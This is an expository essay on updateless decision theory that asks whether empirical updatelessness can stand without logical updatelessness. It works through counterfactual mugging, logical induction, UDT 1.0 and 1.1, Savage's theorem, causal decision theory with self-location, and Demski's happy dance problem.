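# Empirical and Logical Updatelessness: Can One Part of Updateless Decision Theory Stand Without the Other?

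## Background: policies, priors and two kinds of uncertainty

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents such as people, firms and computer programs. An agent that follows UDT acts on the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even when what it has since learned makes another action look better.

An agent can learn by observation, such as looking at how a coin landed, or by calculation, such as working out whether some distant digit of pi is odd. An agent has empirical updatelessness if it chooses as though it had never made the observation, and logical updatelessness (some authors say "computational") if it chooses as though it had never done the calculation. People who work on the theory have tended to treat the empirical kind as easy and the logical kind as hard, which makes it tempting to keep the first and drop the second.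 Whether an agent can do so depends on what each kind requires.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists usually start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if the agent does a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. A lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of $100 has an expected value of $25. An agent that cares only about money, and about every dollar equally, therefore buys the ticket at $20 and turns it down at $30. Most of the puzzles in this field treat dollars as utility in just this way. A good deal of decision theory is an argument over the word "if" in the formula.

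A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes account of any observation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT, Wei Dai (2009) used the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones, drawn one at a time. The colours can come out in 252 orders, and an agent with no reason to favour any of them gives each a prior probability of 1/252. If the first ball is red, the agent rules out the 126 orders that begin with white. Of the 126 that remain, 56 have red in second place, so the probability that the next ball is red is 56/126, or 4/9.

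This striking out and rescaling is Bayesian updating. The general rule, for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, is Bayes' law:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

In words, a hypothesis becomes more probable to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than the agent otherwise expected.

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. For the urn, a policy is a table with one prediction for each sequence of colours the agent might have seen. The agent could fill in the whole table before the first draw by choosing the table with the best average accuracy score over all 252 orders. Dai pointed out that the best table has 4/9 in the slot for "one red ball so far", the same number that updating gives, so the agent behaves as if it had updated even though it never does. This happens because a prediction made after a red ball has no effect on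 the score in worlds where the first ball is white, so those worlds don't affect which number is best in that slot.

The two methods can give different results only if the agent's response to an observation affects worlds where the observation never occurs. This can happen if someone can predict what the agent would do.

### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The best-known puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent then takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

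In causal decision theory, the "if" in the formula is causal. The choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so the agent should take both and be $1,000 better off. In evidential decision theory, the "if" is ordinary conditional probability. Agents who take one box nearly always find the million, so the agent should take one box. Both are expected utility theories. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes them by whether the uncertain states must be causally independent of the agent's acts or only probabilistically independent.

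Newcomb's problem does not test updatelessness, though, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. A second puzzle does, *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov (2009) published on the forum LessWrong. The payoffs here come from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Omega, a being who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays the agent $100 if it would have handed over the $10 and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules.

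| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, the paying policy is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and the refusing policy is worth $0. Once the coin has come up heads and Omega asks for the $10, the probability of heads is 1. Paying then loses $10 with no chance of receiving the $100, which Omega gives only on tails, while refusing loses nothing.

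An updateful agent chooses by expected utility under the probabilities it has after learning how the coin landed, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent uses the prior instead, and pays. Demski and colleagues class both causal and evidential decision theory as updateful, so an agent following either one refuses, even though the two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem.

Nesov's own version had Omega ask for $100 on tails and pay $10,000 on heads, which makes the paying policy worth $4,950. He also closed off the easy ways out. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it cannot pay for the sake of its reputation. It hears of the game only after the toss, so it cannot bind itself in advance, for instance by a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refuses. (The idea had a forerunner. A commenter under the post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had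 reported a similar case from Joshua Von Korff in 2007.)

Nobody in the discussion below Nesov's post disputes the arithmetic. One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way and Omega said it would have handed over the prize, but had simulated the agent and seen it refuse to pay. Anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of agent that pays. Another commenter replied that the agent is not in that position, because the coin has already landed the wrong way. Both are right about the case they describe. They disagree about whether the agent should weigh its options by the probabilities it had before the toss or by the ones it has now, and the definition of expected utility alone does not settle that.

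Before the toss and before Omega has formed its prediction, however, the updateful agent would sign a contract to pay, and would give up any sum under $45 for the chance to sign. Once the coin shows heads, it wants to be released from the contract. An agent is reflectively consistent if it has no wish to replace its own decision procedure. The updateful agent is not reflectively consistent, because it would pay to become a different kind of agent. Much of UDT's appeal is that it promises to remove this conflict.

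*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observations if it is to act as it would have committed to act. Choosing a whole policy rather than a single action is not enough, because an agent that compares the two rows of the table but has already set the probability of heads to 1 looks only at the heads column and refuses. The name "updateless" fits the complete procedure because, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the agent picks its policy before it updates on what it sees.

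Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the prior. One commenter invented No-mega, who rewards agents that would have *refused* Omega. Suppose No-mega pays $100, and let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. The paying policy is then worth $45 × (1 − q) and the refusing policy $100 × q, so paying is better only while q is below 9/29, or about 31%. The standard problem includes Omega's rules in the prior and leaves No-mega out, so this is not an objection to UDT. But an updateless agent pays because of what its prior contains, and with a strange enough prior it would refuse or do something worse.

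Dai's post appeared in August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and used counterfactual mugging as its first worked example. Dai did not yet call the theory "updateless". He later revised it so that the agent picks a whole policy at once instead of one action at a time. *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing the theory.

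### A coin and a digit of pi

How the coin lands in Nesov's puzzle is an empirical fact. Omega could instead let the parity of some far-off digit of pi decide who pays, and the puzzle would then concern a different kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program one knows but whose output one has not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss that one missed, thinking alone cannot reveal it. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, one's uncertainty about the output is logical, meaning that more thinking could remove it without any new observation of the world.

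Bayesian probability handles uncertainty about the coin well but cannot represent uncertainty about the digit. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. A true sentence of mathematics follows from any other, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. The laws of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, then by the same argument, it must be certain of φ's negation. Either way, it cannot assign φ a probability of 1/10, as any sensible person who has not done the calculation would.

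Unlike people, the idealized Bayesian is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem of logical omniscience in a 1962 book on the logic of knowledge. In the usual models, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ, and so on through every chain of proof.

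Logical omniscience is a strong idealization. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows the exact mathematical description of its universe, and so has no empirical uncertainty, but cannot work out most of what the description entails. Any real agent with an exact theory of physics would normally be in this state, which is impossible for a logically omniscient agent.

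This matters for UDT because an updateless agent chooses by its prior, and an ordinary Bayesian prior assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of pi. To be updateless about a digit, an agent needs a prior that allows uncertainty about mathematics. Dai recognized this difficulty from the start. He wrote that his agent was not logically omniscient, gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess the consequences of its choices, and left how that subroutine would work as an open problem.

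The best-developed candidate is a logical inductor, an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical sentences improve as it computes for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which each sentence has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the algorithm's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from them over time. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, for example, this condition implies that the price of "the nth digit is a 7" is close to 10 cents for large n, well before anyone computes the digit. But bad prices on a finite number of days can give a trader only a finite profit, which the condition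 allows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price to zero on day 23. Its early beliefs therefore "can be almost anything", as Demski and colleagues write, which is awkward for an agent that always chooses by its earliest beliefs.

Logical induction is still the usual starting point for the question of how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to the field for mathematicians, presents it as one answer.

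### Three claims

The idea that an agent could keep the coin half of UDT and do without the digit half is really three claims rolled together.

*The Happy Dance Problem*, a blog post, argues that UDT is hard to define even when the uncertainty is empirical. The table for counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent knows what would happen under each policy, and a probability for heads does not supply that knowledge by itself. The $45 calculation makes empirical updatelessness look almost trivial, as if it needed only a Bayesian prior and a search for the best policy. Demski and Garrabrant write that UDT works fine in a Bayesian setting where the prior already contains every possibility. *The Happy Dance Problem* also reports that the search for a logical version of UDT began from a similar idea, that UDT is the simple solution to reflective consistency as long as the uncertainty is empirical.

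Another claim is that logical updatelessness depends on a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody yet has. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a computation had an output it does not have, such as what Omega would have done if an odd digit of pi had been even. Classical logic does not help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant list logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness as two separate open problems, so the claim that one depends on the other needs an argument. The same dependence may also hold in the coin case. An agent's own decision is the output of a computation, so if reasoning about the actions it will not take requires logical counterfactuals, the coin case requires them too.

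The last claim, that the empirical part can stand even if the logical part fails, does not follow from the other two. Suppose a prior and a search for the best policy are enough for coins, but nobody ever finds a satisfactory theory for digits. An agent that updates on what it calculates but not on what it sees might still do badly enough in some problems to want to rewrite itself, which is the defect UDT was meant to fix.

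## Choosing a whole policy from a Bayesian prior

UDT can be stated in one line for coins and other empirical facts. Dai revised that line six months after first writing it, because the first version contained a mistake.

UDT 1.0, from August 2009, handles one observation at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, the agent's response to an observation x is

π*(x) = argmax over a of E(U | π*(x) = a)

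Here π* is the agent's policy, a is any action open to it when it sees x, U is utility, and E is the expected value under the prior. The bar means "given that", and "argmax" picks the action that makes the expression largest. UDT 1.0 puts only one statement after the bar, that its policy assigns a to x, and this can be true whether or not x happens. An updateful agent would also put x there.

UDT 1.1, from February 2010, chooses all the answers together:

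π* = argmax over π of E(U | π* = π)

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister writes both rules as algorithms. A UDT 1.0 agent does a new calculation for each observation. A UDT 1.1 agent calculates once, without using any observation, then stores the best policy and looks up its responses. Both algorithms use a function that gives the probability of each course of events if the agent were to respond in a given way. McAllister, like Dai, doesn't specify how that function works, but in the puzzles below, the rules mostly supply the probabilities.

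Counterfactual mugging calls for a choice after only one observation, so both rules pay. Telling the rules apart requires a problem with two choices that depend on each other. In the one Demski and colleagues use, an agent presses either a red button or a green one. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

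Let g be the prior probability that the agent presses green on the other go, and suppose for simplicity that g doesn't depend on what it presses on this one. Under UDT 1.0, green is worth $10 × g and red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so green is better only if g is above 1/3. An agent with g at 1/5 on each go compares $2 with $4, presses red both times, and leaves with $5. It sees no sign of an error, because when it presses red on one go, red is also the best choice on the other.

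UDT 1.1 compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and picks the one that presses green both times. It doesn't have to guess about the other go because each policy covers both. UDT 1.0's problem also depends on the announcement. Demski and colleagues note that if the two goes looked identical to the agent, they would count as one observation, so a single answer would determine both presses and UDT 1.0 would choose green every time.

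UDT 1.1 requires a much larger search than UDT 1.0. An agent with 20 possible observations and two actions for each has 40 observation–action pairs to evaluate under UDT 1.0, but 1,048,576 policies to compare under UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that makes all its choices in one big computation, which is partly why they still work on UDT 1.0. But UDT 1.1 is the better rule for problems small enough to state in a paragraph.

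### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

An agent that never updates can still learn from evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a variant of counterfactual mugging with two versions. An agent following the same rule in both learns from the evidence in one and ignores it in the other.

Omega's coin is now biased, and the agent does not know by how much. Under the prior, every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration and then makes the official toss. The stakes are the same as before, $10 on heads against $100 on tails. But the agent might pay after some demonstration results and refuse after others, so the rules have to specify which results Omega considers when it predicts whether the agent will pay.

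In Version A, Omega considers only the demonstration that the agent actually saw. What the policy prescribes after one demonstration then has no effect on the payoff after any other, so the agent can work out the best answer for each separately. Let q be the chance, given the demonstration, that the official toss comes up heads. Paying is worth

−$10 × q + $100 × (1 − q) = $100 − $110 × q

and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent should pay if q is below 10/11. (Strictly, the prior probability of seeing that demonstration multiplies both values, but it cannot change which is larger.)

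With every bias equally likely, the value of q after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. After eight heads out of eight, q is 9/10 and paying is worth $1. After nine out of nine, q is 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten out of ten, q is 11/12, paying loses 83 cents on average, and the agent refuses. It has learned about the coin as an ordinary Bayesian would, but it still does not update on the official toss. An updateful agent would refuse after any demonstration.

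In Version B, Omega works out the total probability that the agent would pay if asked, averaged over every bias and every demonstration under the prior, and hands over the $100 with that probability. Call it S. The official toss comes up heads with a prior probability of ½, so a policy is worth

½ × (−$10) × S + ½ × $100 × S = $45 × S

This is largest when S is 1, which means paying after every demonstration. Suppose ten demonstration flips all come up heads. Refusing to pay only in that case would lower S by 1/6 and prior expected value by $7.50, even though the evidence about the coin is as strong as in Version A.

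The average in Version B has to cover the biases as well as the flips. If Omega knew the true bias and averaged only over the demonstrations a coin with that bias would produce, the 10/11 rule would apply again. A coin that often gives ten heads in a row seldom lands tails, so being willing to pay after ten heads would seldom earn the prize.

Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega takes that information into account in reasoning about the agent.

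### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

The same point holds without Omega. Let φ be the statement that the agent's policy answers observation x₁ with action a, and take a set of observations of which exactly one will occur. Then

E(U | φ) = Σ P(x | φ) × E(U | φ, x)

where the sum runs over the observations x. Each term is a branch, a way things might go, and the value of the answer is an average over all the branches, including those in which the agent never sees x₁.

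Suppose the agent's answer to x₁ changes neither the probability of any branch nor the expected utility within any branch except x₁'s own. Then only the term P(x₁) × E(U | φ, x₁) can differ between actions. Since P(x₁) is a fixed positive number, the best action is the one that maximizes E(U | φ, x₁). An updateful agent maximizes the same quantity, so the two agents do the same thing. If the answer has tiny effects on the other branches, they still agree except when the best actions are nearly tied. The urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* meets these conditions exactly, which is why the best table there held the same numbers that updating gives.

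Counterfactual mugging violates these conditions because the agent's answer on heads changes the payoff on tails. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates them because the agent's answer changes the probabilities. If the predictor puts in the million only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million, then an agent's response to a full box affects its chance of seeing one. Few ordinary observations are like this. Today's weather doesn't depend on predictions about who would carry an umbrella if it rained, so an updateless agent that sees rain takes an umbrella.

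So the rule itself does not prevent learning. Whether the agent learns depends on how its prior connects the branches, and *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that this is a serious problem. In one of its examples, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time, and would have paid $10,000 a week had the coin landed the other way. The calculation in week 100 is the same as in week 1, so a UDT agent keeps paying for as long as Omega keeps asking.

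Lizard World is a similar example to No-mega. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance to life on Earth and a 50% chance to life among lizards, who value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy shows it. With the $10 and $100 payoffs, paying Omega on Earth is worth ½ × $45, or $22.50, under the prior. If the lizards' reward is above $45, the agent does better to refuse. Even fifty years of evidence that it lives on Earth won't change its choice, because it refuses for the sake of the reward in the lizard branch.

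It is hard to argue that nobody should have such a prior, because an agent that has to find out what sort of world it is in must start with a broad one, and a broad prior gives some weight to a great many strange worlds. In the essay's dialogue, an imagined critic says that UDT departs from the best action within a branch only when it has a good reason. The reply is that UDT departs when it has a "prior reason", which is not the same as a "good reason".

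The essay considers two repairs. In the first, the agent eventually updates on every fact, however slowly. The critic objects that it would then have an incentive to rewrite itself. In the second, the agent keeps UDT but starts from a prior that limits how much one branch can depend on another. The critic objects that unless reality has the same limits, this amounts to telling agents to be deluded. The essay leaves open whether a prior can be rich enough to learn from and still keep the lizards out.

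The complaint that UDT agents don't learn is therefore wrong about the decision rule but partly right about the priors those agents are likely to have. Policy optimization from a Bayesian prior gives sensible results in the puzzles partly because whoever writes the puzzle also chooses the prior.

### Policies as Savage's acts

According to one argument, choosing policies hardly departs from textbook decision theory. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as though it had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. In his theorem, an act is any function from states of the world to outcomes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this with a decision about whether to live on a boat. The boat is either seaworthy or not, and the act "live on a boat" leads to a life without storm damage in the first state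 and a life with it in the second.

A commenter under the post *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that an "act" in Savage's theorem can be anything that maps each state to an outcome, so a policy counts as an act. In counterfactual mugging, the states are heads and tails, and the policy of paying maps heads to −$10 and tails to +$100. The theorem therefore covers an agent that ranks policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

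The commenter's test case was the absent-minded driver, a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver on his way home will pass two intersections that look the same, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. In the usual version, leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability c at each intersection, his expected utility is 4c(1 − c) + c², which is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Choosing among whole policies avoids a problem that arises if the intersections are treated as the states and his choice at each as the act. That setup breaks one of Savage's axioms, under which the better choice in one state cannot depend on what happens in the others, because the value of continuing at the first intersection depends on what the driver does at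 the second.

The argument requires states to be outside the agent's control, as Thoma describes them. The coin flip meets this condition, but Omega's prediction depends on the policy. The prediction therefore has to be part of the outcomes, and specifying those outcomes requires already knowing what Omega would do under each policy. Savage's axioms also cover preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, including one where the agent keeps the $10 on heads and collects the $100 on tails, which no policy can deliver.

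The argument also doesn't establish updatelessness. Savage's theorem gives the agent probabilities but doesn't settle whether they should be the ones it had before the toss.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, closes this gap, but in the opposite direction from UDT. He derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from one set of axioms. One of these is consequentialism, which here means that once an agent learns that an event has happened, its preferences depend only on outcomes within that event. An updateless agent violates this axiom in counterfactual mugging, since after seeing heads it still counts the $100 it would have received on tails. UDT therefore departs from orthodox theory in how it uses evidence, not in choosing between policies.

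### Causal decision theory with self-location

A theorem about memoryless problems makes the distance look smaller again. A problem is memoryless if the agent's response can depend only on what it sees now, as in the driver's case. Such an agent may not know where it is, so it needs beliefs about its own location as well as the world.

One rule for forming these credences is generalised thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption. The agent's credence that it is in a given situation is the expected number of times it will be in that situation, divided by the expected number of times it will be in any situation that looks the same. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so his credences are 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the second.

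Suppose he now reasons causally about this one turn and assumes that he follows his policy at the other intersection. His credence is 3/5 that he is at the first intersection and 2/5 that he is at the second. If he leaves the road, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 8/5. If he continues from the first, his policy at the second is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and if he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore also has an expected payoff of 8/5. Since the options tie, he has no reason to abandon the policy that looked best before he set out.

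This is an instance of the general result that causal decision theory with generalised thirding can follow every policy that is best from the prior. Piccione and Rubinstein proved it in 1997, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate it in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). It holds because the causal gain from taking an action now, averaged over the places the agent might be, is proportional to the gain in prior expected utility from making that action slightly more likely everywhere. No such change helps at the best policy, so no single action does better than following it.

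Counterfactual mugging fits the theorem if Omega predicts the agent by running an exact copy of it and showing the copy a coin that has landed heads. An agent that sees heads is then either in the real heads world or in Omega's simulation in the tails world, and it gives each a credence of ½. Paying costs $10 in the real world and causes Omega to hand over $100 in the simulation. Causal decision theory therefore values paying at ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, as UDT does. The agent updates on everything it sees, but it still pays because it cannot infer from seeing heads that the real coin landed heads.

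That result requires the copy to be indistinguishable from the original and to care about the money the original receives. The problem must also end with probability 1, and the agent must be able to randomize separately at different moments. If the agent is sure it is not a simulation, causal decision theory still implies that it should refuse.

The theorem also holds in only one direction, since causal decision theory with generalised thirding permits the best policy but can also permit worse ones. In the button problem without the announcement, even a UDT 1.0 agent presses green. But a causal reasoner that expects to press red on the other go gets $5 for red now and nothing for green, so pressing red twice also passes the test. Cooper and colleagues work through a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 passes, even though that probability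 minimises prior expected utility.

Cooper and colleagues also consider predictors that run no copies of the agent. They suggest that an agent might treat an accurate prediction of itself as a copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with a credence of ½ in being the prediction values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. For less simple predictors, they describe the predictor's behaviour as a function of the agent's probabilities for its actions. If that function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, a finite number of simulations can replace the predictor, and the theorem still applies. If the function is merely differentiable, they construct more general beliefs about self-location under which the best policy is still consistent with causal decision theory. For some functions with jumps, they show that no reasonable theory of self-location will always bring causal decision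 theory into line with the best policy.

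## What the prior must say about the agent's own policy

The formula for UDT 1.0 conditions on the statement "my policy assigns a to x", so it assumes that the prior gives this statement a probability. This causes no trouble in counterfactual mugging, because the rules specify what Omega pays under each policy. But an ordinary prior covers events, such as the coin landing heads or the agent handing over $10, and need not cover what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Abram Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits most of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant, shows how this gap can lead an agent to the wrong choice even when all its uncertainty is empirical.

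### The happy dance problem

An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance or stand still. It would rather stand still, because the dance is embarrassing, but it thinks it would probably dance.

| Outcome | Prior probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and a dance | 0.4 | $900 |

The money in the story doesn't depend on the dancing, so the agent should stand still. This is easy for an updateful agent, because once it has the money, it compares $900 for dancing with $1,000 for standing still. An updateless agent has to compare the policies "if money, then dance" and "if money, then no dance" from the prior, which requires conditioning on a policy.

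The obvious method is to read each policy as a material conditional, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. "If money, then dance" then rules out one row of the table, money without a dance. The other two rows add up to 0.9, so after rescaling, the chance of money is 4/9 and the policy is worth 4/9 × $900 = $400. "If money, then no dance" rules out the 0.4 row instead, which leaves 0.6. The chance of money falls to 1/6 and the policy is worth about $167, so the agent dances.

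The method goes wrong because a material conditional is true in every world without money, whatever the agent would have done there. Conditioning on either policy keeps all of the no-money probability and removes some of the money probability. Standing still removes more of it because the agent expected to dance, so standing still looks like a way of making the money less likely. If d is the prior probability of dancing given money, the method assigns dancing a value of $900 × d/(1 + d) and standing still a value of $1,000 × (1 − d)/(2 − d). Dancing has the higher value whenever d is above about 0.54.

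*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) also conditions on a policy in this way. It studies agents that act repeatedly, and in one of its theories the probability of the next observation is conditional on the set of all histories consistent with the agent's future policy. Every history without money is consistent with both policies, so this theory gives the same 4/9 and 1/6. Its agent also updates on what it has already seen, so it would stand still once the money arrived. But before then, an agent that planned to stand still would put its chance of getting the money at 1/6 and would pay at most $167 to enter a game worth $500.

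### Changing one conditional probability

An earlier post, *Conditioning on Conditionals*, proposed a different method. The prior probability of dancing given money is 0.8. To evaluate a policy, the agent sets this probability to 1 or 0 and changes the rest of the prior as little as possible.

The post defines "as little as possible" using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence is not symmetric, so there are several ways to minimise it, and the post compares three on a test case. The case has two observations and two actions, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Suppose the agent considers taking the first action whenever it makes the first observation. Two of the definitions rule out the combination that breaks this policy and spread its probability evenly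 over the other three, which lowers the chance of the first observation from 1/2 to 1/3. One of these two amounts to conditioning on the material conditional. The definition that the post adopts moves the whole 1/4 to the combination of first observation and first action, so the chance of the first observation stays at 1/2. The post's reason is that choosing how to respond to an observation should not change how likely the observation is.

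With this method, the chance of money in the happy dance problem stays at 0.5 under both policies. Dancing is worth $450 and standing still is worth $500, so the agent stands still.

In some problems, however, a response does change how likely the observation is. The standard example is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the other only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that agents following either causal or evidential decision theory take both boxes. Leaving the $1,000 behind no longer gives the evidential agent evidence that the million is there, because it can already see whether it is. If the predictor is perfect, these agents always find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

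An updateless agent is supposed to do better, but it doesn't if it evaluates policies by changing only one conditional probability. This method holds fixed the agent's prior probability f that the second box is full. Leaving the $1,000 behind when that box is full then has an expected cost of f × $1,000 and no benefit, whatever f is. So the agent plans to take both boxes, and the predictor leaves the second one empty.

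*Conditioning on Conditionals* acknowledges the problem and suggests a workaround. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, one could change the conditional probability for the real agent and the copy at the same time. The copy's response would then affect what the real agent sees. Cooper and colleagues likewise count the predictor's simulation as another instance of the agent. *Conditioning on Conditionals* calls its own fix unsatisfying because it requires knowing in advance where all the agent's copies are.

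### Two problems with the same prior

A better formula for conditioning would not have helped, because the prior lacks the information that separates the two kinds of problem. The happy dance numbers show this. Suppose Omega is right 80% of the time and hands out the money when it predicts that the agent would dance on seeing it. Suppose also that the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to being a dancer.

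| | Would dance, gets money | Would dance, no money | Would not dance, gets money | Would not dance, no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Omega's version | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In both rows, the probability is 0.5 for no money, 0.4 for money with a dance, and 0.1 for money without a dance. An agent whose prior covers only money and dancing therefore has the same prior in both problems, but the better action differs. Standing still is worth $500 and dancing $450 in the original problem, while in Omega's version standing still is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 and dancing 0.8 × $900 = $720.

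The rows differ only in what the agent would have done in the worlds where no money came. Demski solves this by putting such facts into the prior. He calls them observation counterfactuals, meaning statements about what the agent's code would do on a given input. They are true or false even if the input never arrives. He writes "on seeing money, the agent would dance" as M ◻→ H. He requires only that if M ◻→ H is true and the money comes, the agent dances.

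Conditioning on an observation counterfactual removes worlds without money as well as worlds with it. In the original problem, conditioning on "would dance" removes a fifth of each kind, so the chance of money stays at 1/2. In Omega's version, it removes a fifth of the worlds with money and four fifths of the worlds without, so the chance of money rises to 4/5. The agent now stands still in the original problem and dances in Omega's version. By the same reasoning, it leaves the $1,000 behind when it faces the transparent boxes.

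Observation counterfactuals concern the actions an agent would take after observations it does not make, whereas decision theorists usually worry about the consequences of actions it does not take. One commenter thought observation counterfactuals might duplicate ordinary causal reasoning, and sketched an agent with a causal model of the world in which some nodes are marked as under its control. If none of the marked nodes is inside Omega, this agent takes both boxes even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If Omega is known to simulate the agent and the agent plans as if it controlled the simulation, it takes one box even when the boxes are transparent. The commenter described the marking as "magical". Demski agreed, and added that the sketch leaves out how to compute the value of a strategy, since a strategy specifies different actions in different worlds and so is not a setting of any one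 node.

### Would an agent that knew itself have this prior?

Another commenter objected that an updateless agent presumably never does the happy dance, so it shouldn't give itself a 0.8 chance of dancing. The wrong answer may come from the agent's ignorance about itself, not from how it conditions on policies.

Demski called this a serious issue and admitted that he had not thought of it when he wrote the post. His first reply was that agents which learn have no excuse for badly wrong estimates of their own behaviour, but UDT keeps a fixed prior, so the argument doesn't apply to it. He found this unsatisfying, since failing through ignorance of oneself "seems like a particularly damning sort of failure". His later essay *Coherent Care* further supports the objection, arguing that something is wrong with judging a decision theory by its performance in a case where the agent's beliefs don't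 match what actually happens when that kind of agent faces the problem.

A stronger reply is that self-knowledge doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will dance if the money comes. Under the material conditional, dancing is then worth about $450 and standing still about nothing, because nearly all the worlds consistent with standing still have no money in them. The agent therefore dances, as it expected. If it is instead almost certain that it will stand still, standing still is worth about $500 and dancing about nothing, so it stands still. Both priors are accurate, and each is a fixed point, a set of beliefs that leads the agent to act as they predict. The agent that expects to dance loses $50 on average and never finds that its beliefs were wrong.

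Demski considers having the agent choose the better fixed point. To compare them, the agent has to ask what would happen under each, and neither prior contains the answer. The choice therefore requires a counterfactual beyond the probability distribution, which he had argued an updateless agent needs.

It also has trouble with some predictors. One way to build a self-aware prior is with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs which can themselves consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would refute itself. If a predictor consults the same oracle as the agent, choosing a fixed point changes the prediction in the right way. But if a predictor recomputes the oracle's answers in a slightly different way, the choice may not change its prediction, and the agent would then misjudge what depends on its policy.

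Demski eventually conceded that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities for one's own actions at all, and that his example might need more than a simple correction. He still held that, even for an agent with no logical uncertainty, UDT is a simple, well-defined theory only if one also assumes a basic "policy" object with known probabilistic relationships to everything else.

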